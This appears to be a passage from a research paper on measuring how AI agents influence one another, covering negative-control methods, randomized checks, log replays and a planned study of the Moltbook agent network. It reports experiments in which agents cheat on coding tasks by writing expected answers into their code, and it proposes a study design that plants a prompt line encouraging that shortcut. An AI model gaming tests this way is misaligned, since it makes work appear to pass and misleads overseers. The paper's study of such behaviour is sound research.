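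Good predictions on synthetic data do not establish that the learned controls are valid, and the training penalties are a reason for doubt. One penalty pushes W to be unrelated to the treatment once the measured covariates are fixed, but a valid W has to be unrelated to the treatment only when the hidden context is also fixed. In the linear example, a valid W is correlated with A because both reflect U. If training removed that correlation completely, the first estimating equation would become 2a = 1.6, and the estimate would be the naive 0.8. A similar penalty on Z, fully enforced, would also give 0.8. The network balances these penalties against other goals, so it may fall well short of enforcing them fully, but nothing in the training ensures that the resulting controls are valid.

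Another problem is that the network computes the learned Z from the history of the treatment and the measured covariates, a history that the bridge equation already holds fixed. Any variation left in Z is therefore random noise from the network and contains no information about the hidden context. The paper's identification theorem assumes valid and informative controls, so it does not resolve either problem.

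Learning is much safer when the analyst first restricts the network's inputs. If the focal agent's text from before first contact is independent of A given U, then so is any score that a fixed network computes from that text. The same reasoning applies to the peer's private files and Z. The analyst should train the network on separate runs, so that the scores cannot fit chance patterns in the runs used for the estimate. The network can then learn which features of each text best reflect the shared context, and the analyst can check in the new runs whether Z predicts W at a fixed A. Learning can strengthen weak controls in this way, but the evidence that they are valid still comes from timestamps and access records.

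## Checking the method against randomized experiments

Researchers can't prove from the logs that W and Z are valid, but they can use an experiment to check the estimate that W and Z produce. In some runs, they choose the peer's behaviour at random. The shared context is then the same on average whatever the peer does, so the unadjusted difference in the focal agent's behaviour is the true peer effect. In other runs, they let the peer act on its own, compute the negative control estimate from the logs, and compare it with the true effect.

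Such comparisons are rare among people, because a student can't live through the same term twice with a different friend. A researcher can restart an agent from a saved conversation any number of times. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment that continued each of 432 opening conversations fifteen times, each time with a different follow-up message. One message only asked the agent to confirm or revise its estimate, as a control for the effect of being asked again. These experiments are also cheap. Ozer and colleagues paid US$51 in model fees for their main trial of 420 teams, or about 12 cents per team.

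### A precedent from Facebook

*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) reports the best-known comparison of this kind among people. For a small random sample of user–link pairs, Facebook's News Feed did not show the user that a friend had shared the link. Users who saw the friend's post shared the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% when the post was hidden, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

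Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experimental control group with users who, for ordinary reasons, had not seen a friend share the link. The unadjusted ratio was 28.5, more than four times the experimental ratio. After adjusting for age and gender, it was still more than three times the experimental ratio. Also adjusting for one closely related past behaviour, how often the user had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, reduced it to 8.9. With 3,719 variables it was 7.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from the experimental result.

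The size of the bias depends on whether the peer effect is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The peer effect is defined here as a difference in percentage points, and on that scale the naive estimate was 0.126 and the true one 0.111, so the naive estimate was only 13% too high. The ratio exaggerates the error because few people share a link they have not seen a friend post.

This study tested ordinary adjustment, not negative controls, and its success challenges the case for the more complicated method. If an agent's logs contain a long record of closely related behaviour, adjusting for that record may remove most of the bias. But adjustment barely helped with websites that few users had shared before, because there was little past behaviour to adjust for. A new kind of shortcut would present the same problem, and the focal agent's earlier shortcuts would also make a poor W.

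### What peers do to agents in experiments

Ozer and colleagues' trial gives a true effect for each of seven models. Each figure below is the percentage of 60 agents that cheated:

| Model | Peer reports the broken test | Peer is silent | Peer admits cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.0 | 78.3 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.3 | 100 | 98.3 |
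| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| All models | 55.7 | 62.9 | 66.2 |

The overall rise of 3.3 points after an admission of cheating describes none of these models well. It is an average of a 20-point rise in DeepSeek, no change in three models, and a small fall in Kimi, which amounts to four agents out of 60.

Timing explains part of the pattern. By the time the peer posted, 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 68% of Kimi agents had already written the expected answer into their code, compared with only 20% of DeepSeek and Qwen agents. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also never opened the peer's message. But timing does not explain the Gemini results, since only 3% of Gemini agents had already cheated and nearly all went on to cheat whatever the peer wrote. The two Claude models usually read the message and never cheated. Ozer and colleagues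 noticed the role of timing only after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

Effects are much larger when an agent has to respond directly to a peer that disagrees. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models classify short texts, then classify them again after reading another model's opposite answer and explanation. Most pairs of models scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no movement towards the peer) to 1 (the largest possible movement).

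These scores are not directly comparable with the 3.3 points. They cover only cases where the models disagreed, and they count movement towards the peer separately from movement away from it. No model was asked to reconsider without a peer, so the scores also include any effect of being asked again. That effect may be small, since answers hardly moved when the peer agreed, but the peer's agreement could also have kept them from moving.

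Scores varied about twice as much across receiving models as across peers (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10). They also depended on whether the prompt included the receiver's own earlier answer. When Llama-70B disagreed with Qwen-72B about sarcasm, Qwen scored 0.13 with its earlier answer in the prompt and 0.76 without it. An operator could therefore change the peer effect by changing how much history an agent receives, even if the peer stays the same.

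### Crowds and feeds

An effect can also build up over many agents. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how popular each one was. For each of 13 models, they created 17 separate "worlds" in which agents took turns recommending songs based on their titles and lyrics. In one world, the agents could not see one another's choices. In eight, they saw a running count of recommendations, and in the other eight, the songs were also sorted by popularity.

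In every model, the counts shifted recommendations away from what the agents chose independently. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure with counts alone and four times with the ordered list, but the comparison is rough because the human participants heard real songs. Worlds with identical set-ups also ended up with different favourites. In all 13 models, with the ordered list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did.

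The world without counts is useful for testing negative controls because no agent there can influence another. Early and late choices still agree, since agents running the same model tend to like the same songs. Any peer effect that a method estimates in this world is therefore an error caused by shared taste.

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, varied the number of sources while holding exposure fixed. In logs from a real campaign, the two would usually vary together. Twelve agents debated a policy for six rounds while either one hostile account or four delivered exactly 60 views of the same argument. Four accounts moved opinions 0.057 points more than one did in the main set of models and 0.040 points less in a set of larger variants, on a scale from −3 to 3. Both intervals include zero. An analyst who defines A as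 the number of peers posting a message should therefore also account for how often the focal agent saw it.

A large log can contain little independent evidence. Usman and Williamson's 448 trials produced 35,616 posts, but they estimated uncertainty from 112 matched blocks of trials because posts within a trial influence one another.

An average over all these settings would hide both thresholds and differences between models. In experiments with older models, *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash kept its opinion until more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its opinion when only a minority disagreed. One more dissenting peer could therefore have almost no effect in one deployment and a large effect in another.

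Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran a receiving agent with a message removed or scrambled and everything else unchanged. For Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected a wrong answer and 1.2% turned a right answer into a wrong one. Reporting only the net gain of 4.5 points would hide the harm. Most messages had neither effect.

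An experimental benchmark from one setting provides little evidence about whether an estimate from another is correct. The experiment has to use the same model, task, message and timing as the logs.

### A validation study, step by step

Nobody appears to have run such a comparison for negative controls on AI agents. A workable design would be:

1. Pick a model and a task on which agents sometimes cheat. DeepSeek V4 Pro would be suitable for the coding tasks above. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol would not, because an agent that never or always cheats leaves no variation to explain.
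2. In a random half of the runs, add a line to both agents' prompts stating that only the visible tests matter. Keep the record of which runs had it away from the analyst. Run a pilot to confirm that the peer sometimes cheats and sometimes does not, both with the line and without it.
3. Assign each run at random to one of three arms. In the *logged* arm, the peer acts on its own and the focal agent reads its work. In the *randomized* arm, a coin flip decides whether the focal agent reads a submission that cheats or one that does not. In the *zero-effect* arm, the peer acts on its own, but the focal agent reads a submission from some other run, picked at random.
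4. In every run, record candidate controls before the focal agent reads anything.
5. Give an analyst the logs from the logged and zero-effect arms as two unlabelled sets, without the text of the submission that the focal agent read. The analyst chooses W and Z and registers an estimate for each set.
6. Compare the estimates with the randomized result and with zero.
7. Repeat the study with other hidden causes, such as a faulty test tool, and with deliberate leaks of known size.

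Random assignment to the arms matters because, as Eckles and Bakshy point out, many older comparisons used experimental and observational data that also differed in place, time or measurement. A gap between the two results could therefore have causes other than confounding.

In the randomized arm, the submissions should come from peers that worked under the same hidden context as the focal agent. A peer that read the line about visible tests may mention it in a code comment. Mixing submissions across contexts would therefore give the focal agent different clues from those in the logged arm, and the true effects in the two arms could differ.

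The zero-effect arm is a better test than the acne and height one because its outcome is cheating itself. The hidden line still makes the two agents behave alike, but the logged peer cannot be the cause of that similarity as long as no unlogged channel connects them.

Experimenters also need to check that messages reach agents in time to affect their decisions. In Ozer and colleagues' first pilot, 36 agents received notice of a message only after they had decided to submit, and none read the message. A true effect of zero would then have resulted from when the software sent the notice.

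The logged arms need far more runs than the randomized one. In the invented deployment with no peer effect, about 400 randomized runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points. Matching that with negative controls based on the documentation habits described earlier takes about 14,600 logged runs. If W and Z responded to the hidden line as strongly as cheating does, about 1,700 would be enough. At 12 cents a run, each logged arm would cost roughly $1,800 with the weaker controls and $200 with the stronger ones, so even the weaker controls are affordable for a short task.

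### A cheaper version from an existing trial

A researcher can also create confounded logs by discarding part of a randomized trial, as described in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (2020). For example, suppose a coin flip decided the peer's behaviour and the hidden line was present in half the runs. Among runs with the line, the researcher keeps 80% of those where the peer cheated and 20% of the others. Among runs without the line, the researcher keeps 10% of those where the peer cheated and 90% of the others. The remaining data have the same confounding as the invented deployment, and the full trial still gives the true effect. This discards half the runs, but if the estimator accepts weights, the researcher can keep every run and weight it instead.

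*RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* (2023) favours this approach over simulated data, which give the researcher more freedom to choose convenient assumptions. With agents, though, the researcher still decides how the context and the peer's behaviour are related, so the approach cannot test whether the controls would remain valid when a real peer responds to a real prompt.

Ozer and colleagues have released their transcripts, which would allow a small trial run. The analyst would not know which model each team used, so the model would be the hidden context. The researcher would discard some teams so that, in those that remained, admissions of cheating went mostly to models that cheat often. W could be the focal agent's coding style before the peer posted, and Z a teammate's style in the same period. Only about 420 agents would remain from the teams with an honest or a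 cheating peer, so the trial could reveal a large failure but could not confirm that the method is accurate.

### What would count for and against the method

The strongest support for the method would be an estimate close to zero in the zero-effect arm, where the naive estimate should be about 50 points, and an estimate close to the randomized result in the logged arm. Closeness has to be judged by the difference between the two estimates and the interval around that difference, because two estimates can disagree even if both are statistically significant or neither is.

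One success could be luck, so the study should cover perhaps 20 combinations of task, hidden cause and model. If the 95% intervals are well calibrated, about one of the 20 should miss the true effect, and the chance that four or more miss is less than 2%. The deliberate leaks should also shift the estimates by about the predicted amount. If a large leak makes no difference, the estimate is probably not using W as the theory describes.

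The method would fail if analysts working from logs regularly chose controls that left as much bias as the naive estimate. This would be a failure even if other controls in the same logs would have worked, because in practice nobody tells the analyst which controls are good. A milder negative result would be that ordinary adjustment for W, Z and a long behavioural record came just as close to the truth, as it nearly did on Facebook. The extra runs that negative controls need would then not make the estimate more accurate.

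A result would be uninformative if its interval were so wide, say 80 points, that it could contain both zero and the naive estimate. The comparison also can't show that the method removes bias unless the naive estimate is biased. Eckles and Bakshy describe two earlier studies, with 445 and 202 participants, that reported that adjustment removed bias even though their unadjusted and experimental results were statistically indistinguishable.

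Even a clear success would apply most directly to deployments like the one tested. The experiment has a single hidden factor, the planted line, and the researcher knows that both agents received it. In a real product, several hidden factors may affect the logs, including some that neither control picks up.

### When someone can intervene

An operator who can run the validation study can often answer the original question without negative controls. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) measures how agents' opinions move after each exposure to a message. It similarly notes that choosing among the explanations for one of the patterns it found would take controlled message interventions.

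| Intervention | Better than negative controls when | Main way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize what the focal agent receives | The operator controls the channel and can wait for new runs | The message arrives by another route, or too late |
| Update some peers' prompts or models before others | The operator cannot edit messages but can choose the order of updates at random | The update affects the focal agent in other ways |
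| Replay a log without the message | Someone can restore the focal agent's full state, including its hidden prompt | Other messages have the same effect, or the replay differs from the original |

The simplest experiment is to withhold or delay a random share of the peer's messages, as Facebook did. Delaying messages until the focal agent has finished its next file disrupts the team less than deleting them. The experiment measures the effect of closing the channel, which is often what an operator wants to know.

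The experimental estimate may differ from the average peer effect even when both estimates are correct. If the operator withholds only messages that report a shortcut, the experiment covers only runs in which the peer cheated, and 89% of those runs in the invented deployment had the hidden line. If the peer effect is 30 points without the line and 5 points with it, as in the earlier example, it averages 17.5 points over all runs but only 7.8 over runs in which the peer cheated.

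A staggered update works as an instrumental variable. Suppose an operator gives a random half of the peers a prompt that discourages shortcuts and leaves the focal agents' prompts alone. If the peers' cheating rate falls by 30 percentage points and the focal agents' by 3, the estimated peer effect is 3/30, or 10 percentage points. This estimate applies to runs in which the new prompt changed what the peer did. If there were no true effect, getting a standard error of 5 points would require about 4,400 independent runs, which is fewer than with the weak negative controls but more than with the strong ones.

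The division by 30 also magnifies mistakes. If the new prompt makes peers write clearer notes, and those notes alone lower the focal agents' cheating by 2 points, the estimate is off by nearly 7 points. A new base model is riskier than a new line in a prompt because it changes almost everything the peer does. An update that reaches both agents at once can't serve as an instrument because it becomes part of the shared context.

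If the operator first updates the deployments with the most cheating, the update depends on the hidden context. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen rule this out for an instrument but not for Z, so the update might still serve as Z, as long as it affects Y and W only through the peer's behaviour. These uses of updates follow from the general theory, and no experiment on agents appears to have tested them.

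### Replaying a log without a message

A replay restores the focal agent to the moment before its decision, deletes the peer's message and lets the agent decide again. The original run and the replay otherwise contain the same prompt and history, so shared context cannot confound the comparison.

The result needs a baseline because agents do not always give the same answer when a conversation is replayed. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, replayed 220 cases in which agents had accepted a false claim about a colleague's travel. With the whole conversation intact, they gave the false answer only 58% of the time. Deleting the selected messages reduced this to 2%. Comparing the deletion only with the original log would have overstated its effect by 42 percentage points.

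Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) builds this baseline into the method by resampling a decision several times with nothing changed. A hosted model's output can vary even at temperature zero, so Shah's software reports how often a replay matches the original action. Another safeguard is a sham deletion. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an idea appeared in 95.8% of unchanged replays, 96.0% of replays with a sham deletion and 2.1% of replays without the messages that supported it.

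Deleting one message can badly understate the influence of a group. In Chidichimo's constructed conversations where either of two messages was enough to produce a violation, the original violation rate was 99%. Deleting the single most important message lowered it to 81%, while deleting the selected group lowered it to 7%. With three interchangeable messages, the rates after these deletions were 99% and 10%. Redundancy was also common in conversations that the agents wrote themselves, where Chidichimo classed 61% of 485 violations as redundant. An operator who replays logs with one peer's message missing may therefore conclude that peers have little influence, even when together they cause most of the violations.

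Replaying only the incidents also estimates the effect only among incidents. To estimate the average peer effect, the operator would have to replay a random sample of decisions, including those where the focal agent behaved well. Real tools with side effects are another obstacle, and Shah excludes them because a replay might send a second refund or delete a file again.

### When only logs are available

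The outside analyst usually cannot use any of these alternatives, because replay requires the hidden prompt and the other two require control over a live deployment. An analyst can build a copy of the deployment with a guessed prompt and measure a true peer effect in the copy. But Laustsen and colleagues' results suggest that even a difference in what the agent remembers could make that effect differ from the one in the real deployment.

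Operators can be in the same position after an incident. The model version may no longer be available, the test server may have changed, or the agents may have acted on real websites that nobody can reset. A new experiment would then test the current system rather than the one involved in the incident.

Negative controls are most useful in these cases, provided the logs contain many comparable runs and a good record of what happened before contact. A small experiment on a similar system can still rule out controls that leak and supply limits for the sensitivity ranges. If the logs cover only a handful of incidents, neither the experiment nor the controls can recover the average effect in the original deployment.

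## A trial application: public records of the agent network Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Like Reddit, it has topical forums, called submolts, where agents post, comment on posts or other comments, and vote. Anyone can read it, so outside analysts have access to a large set of real agent logs. Nobody has yet carried out the study planned below, which would use these logs.

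In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) describe a public archive they built by polling the site every two minutes for new posts. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben Chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) analysed 2,894,804 posts and 1,479,965 comments from that archive, dated January 27 to May 6. The archive records each comment's author, time and text, and the post or comment it replied to. It has no field for the agent's model, its prompt or what the agent had seen before writing.

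The public record also has gaps. In the release documented by Gautam and colleagues, which ends on April 14, only 23.8% of the posts that received comments have any comments in the archive. Gautam and colleagues withheld the list of which agents follow which because it might reveal groups of agents with the same owner. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, note that the site publishes vote totals but not who voted.

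### What the agents have in common

Most of what is known about the shared context comes from *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent on a schedule, by default every 30 minutes. The agent then downloads a checklist, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows it. Two other files describe what the agent can do on the site (skill.md) and what limits apply (rules.md). One edit to these files can therefore change the behaviour of every agent at about the same time.

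Using saved copies of the files, Zerhoudi and colleagues dated six such changes. After new limits on first-day activity took effect on February 8, the average new agent's first-day actions fell by 88%. After a redesign around March 1, which told agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. The limits probably don't account for the whole 88% drop, because many accounts that joined after them may have been trading bots that would have done little besides trade anyway. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 356,389 automated token-trading posts on February 9, 96% of that day's posts. For a study of peer effects, the dates of the changes matter more than the exact sizes of the drops, because they let an analyst compare only replies written under the same instructions.

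Other shared factors are harder to observe. Each agent has a private personality file, which its owner can edit. Only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profile, and 89% of those name Claude, which reveals little about the rest. The feed ranks posts by score, but nobody outside the company has a record of which posts it showed to which agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) estimates that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through the feed of new posts, but this is inferred from the posts' low vote counts.

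The evidence conflicts on how many agents each person owns. Li cites a security investigation that found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked accounts on X, almost all of them tied to a single agent. Many registered agents may never have posted, and one person can hold several X accounts, which could explain the difference. In Li's early data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all on February 5. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one operator probably ran all four, so an analyst who treated them as separate agents could easily mistake a single script for contagion.

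Li tried to separate human steering from agent behaviour by how regularly each agent posted, measured as the standard deviation of the time between its posts divided by the mean. Of the agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1). However, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the checklist's schedule changed from every four hours to every 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of Li's two weeks of data. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days and then exactly every 30 minutes for five more would score about 1.24, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced.

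Li validates the classification mainly with an outage that forced owners to log their agents in again. Li reports in one place that human-run agents returned first, and in another that scheduled agents resumed before their owners re-engaged. The classification is therefore too uncertain to use as a record of who was steering an agent.

### What earlier studies compared

Feng and colleagues report that conflict is contagious. Comments were hostile 3.6% of the time when the post above them was not hostile and 13.7% when it was. For replies to an early comment, the figures were 11.1% and 25.9%. A language model labelled each text without seeing the post or comment above it. But the threads being compared may also differ in topic, forum and the agents they attract. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, about 36% of political posts and comments were toxic and 0.2% were entirely safe. A political thread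 could therefore contain many hostile comments even if no agent responded to another's tone.

Zerhoudi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They attribute much of the toxicity to the commenters because only 29.8% of toxic comments appeared under a toxic post. But only 3.1% of all items were toxic, so 29.8% is nearly ten times what random matching would suggest. (This comparison is rough because the 3.1% covers posts and comments together.) Their data therefore contain the same kind of association as MoltNet's. Ten accounts wrote 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious items, so a few agents' fixed habits could account for a good part of this association.

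Ben Chaabane and colleagues measured negative sentiment, which is broader than hostility. They found that 29.67% of replies to negative items were negative, and concluded that negativity mostly fades into neutral replies. Estimating a peer effect, however, requires a comparison with replies to neutral items, 17.37% of which were negative. The naive estimate is about 12 percentage points. When they matched replies to parents at random, the negative share of replies to negative items fell from 29.67% to 19.67%, but random matching removes shared topics as well as influence.

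They also found little sign that sentiment spreads from one day to the next. The average sentiment of posts correlated at 0.550 with that of same-day comments and 0.540 with that of next-day comments. These correlations are weak evidence for or against influence. The median first comment arrives 55 seconds after the post, so most influence on replies would appear within the day, and any shared factor that changes slowly would produce two similar correlations.

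*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes "interaction without influence". The study compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on an item with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to that item, and the result was much the same for random posts from the same day. This is a stronger comparison than MoltNet's because each agent serves as its own control, which removes the effect of any model or personality file that stayed constant.

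The analysis can still miss influence. If an owner has an agent work on one subject for a week, the agent may comment on posts about that subject. When the owner switches to another subject, the agent's posts become less similar to those it commented on, which could cancel out a real effect. Averaging over 20 posts could also hide a brief effect. The result does not contradict MoltNet's, which concerns the tone of an agent's immediate reply rather than the subject of its later posts.

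*Attraction, Not Adaptation*, the study of forum language mentioned earlier, has a related problem. Li and colleagues found that newcomers' first posts already resembled those in the forum they joined, and they interpret this as agents choosing compatible forums. But an agent may read a forum before first posting there, so some of the resemblance could come from the forum's influence.

### A design for one effect

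The trial would test whether a hostile comment makes the reply to it more hostile. The peer agent wrote the parent comment, and the focal agent wrote the reply. A is 1 if the parent comment attacks or insults someone, and Y is 1 if the reply does. MoltNet's labelling prompt is suitable for labelling both. The analyst would use data from after February 5, compare only replies written under the same version of the instructions, and adjust for the forum and for the topic and tone of the post at the top of the thread, because that post may have provoked both comments.

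An obvious pair of controls would be the focal agent's earlier tone as W and the peer's earlier tone in other threads as Z. This pair might correct for bias from an interest or a model that the two agents share, but it doesn't correct for bias from which agents choose to reply.

Suppose that hot-tempered agents write hostile replies 45% of the time and calm agents 5% of the time, whatever they are answering. Suppose also that hot-tempered agents write 52% of the replies to hostile comments and 15% of the replies to other comments. Then 25.8% of replies to hostile comments are hostile, compared with 11.0% of the others. These figures nearly match MoltNet's, even though the peer effect in this example is zero. If agents choose what to answer by the comment's tone, then once that tone is fixed, the peer's temper is unrelated to the traits of the agent that replied, so Z does not predict W and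 relevance fails.

Z can come from the focal agent instead, because the theorem does not require Z to describe the peer. In the proposed design, W is whether the focal agent's last top-level post before the parent comment was hostile, and Z is whether an older post by the same agent in a different forum was hostile. Top-level posts are safer than comments because a comment's tone may depend on what it was answering. Posts also have timestamps, whereas the archive keeps only the latest version of each profile, which may postdate the exchange.

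Suppose also that hot-tempered agents are hostile in 21% of their posts and calm agents in 1%. W is then hostile for 11.4% of replies to hostile comments and 4.0% of other replies, a difference of 7.4 points. Z's association with Y is twice its association with W, so the method subtracts 2 × 7.4 points from the naive estimate of 14.8 points and gives the correct answer of zero. Subtracting only 7.4 points would leave a false effect of 7.4 points.

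If 5% of parent comments are hostile, reaching a standard error of 2 points would require about 39,000 independent replies. Ben Chaabane and colleagues count 189,441 replies beyond the first in a chain, but only 20,309 agents wrote all the archive's comments, so many replies share an author and may not be independent. The design also needs agents that both post and comment. In Price and colleagues' early sample, only 4,032 of 15,083 active accounts did both.

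| Condition | Reason to accept it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| W is unrelated to the parent comment once U is fixed | W came first | The peer may have read W and be responding to it |
| Z does not affect the reply | It is older and in another forum | The agent may remember it |
| Z is unrelated to W once U is fixed | They are separate posts | The owner may have written both |
| Z predicts W (relevance) | The logs can show whether it does | Two types of post cannot separate many types of agent |
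| Each kind of agent answers both kinds of comment (overlap) | Ordinary feeds mix the two | Some accounts may answer only hostile comments |
| The parent's tone is unrelated to how the agent would reply, once U is fixed (ignorability) | U includes the agent's temper | The agent decides whether to reply after reading the comment |

Published studies disagree about agents' memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that agents have no persistent memory across sessions, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* lists agent-level memory among Moltbook's features. Even without memory, an agent could read its old posts again, because under the checklist used from March onwards, agents were to respond first to activity on their own posts. Using only older posts that nobody had answered would reduce this risk.

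Owners are a more serious problem because if an owner writes an agent's hostile posts but leaves the replies to the agent, W and Z rise together for a reason that does not affect Y. This would move the estimate back towards the naive one, as the shared documentation template did in an earlier example. Repetitive bots cause a similar problem. Gautam and colleagues found that 18.5% of comments repeated another by the same author. The analyst should identify these bots from what they wrote before the parent comment, because excluding replies for being repetitive would select on the outcome.

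### Replies that nobody wrote

The most likely violation is in the last row of the table. An agent answers a comment only if it sees the comment in the feed or thread and then decides to reply.

The feed may be less of a problem than it first seems. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments shared only 3.2% of their vocabulary with the posts they answered, and concluded that agents mostly respond to whatever appears in the feed. If every agent sees the same ranking, the feed doesn't send hostile material to hostile agents in particular. But an agent's choice of whom to follow can affect what it sees. The instructions encouraged more following from February 25, and the archive doesn't include the follow list.

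The agent's own decision whether to reply is harder to deal with, because it can depend on the parent's tone. In Ben Chaabane and colleagues' data, negative posts received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, while Feng and colleagues found that most hostile comments received no reply.

Suppose all agents have the same temper, and each would write a hostile reply to 10% of the comments it sees, whatever their tone. They answer every ordinary comment. When a comment is hostile, they post all their hostile replies but only half of the calm ones. Of every 100 agents that see a hostile comment, 10 then reply with hostility and 45 reply calmly, so 18% of the replies are hostile, compared with 10% for ordinary comments. The share rises because some calm agents don't reply, not because any agent became more hostile. W and Z cannot correct the 8-point difference, because agents that reply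 to hostile comments have the same temper as all the others.

If adding W and Z reduced a naive difference of 15 points to nearly zero, with a narrow interval, that would be good evidence that lasting differences between agents explain most of the association. If a clear difference remained, hostility might be spreading, calm agents might be staying silent, or owners might have written some of the posts used for the controls. The archive could not distinguish between these explanations.

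A record of what each agent saw would help most. The analyst could then include every agent that saw a comment and count silence as no hostile reply. In the example above, 10% of agents would reply with hostility in either case, and the estimated effect would correctly be zero. The analyst could also use the record to see how the feed distributes hostile comments.

Dated fingerprints of the personality files, like those suggested earlier for prompts, would show when an owner changed an agent's instructions. A log of which posts came directly from a person would address the main doubt about W and Z. A record of each agent's model would probably do less to reduce the bias, because an agent's earlier posts already partly reflect its model's habits. It would still show when an agent switched models and allow a separate estimate for each model.
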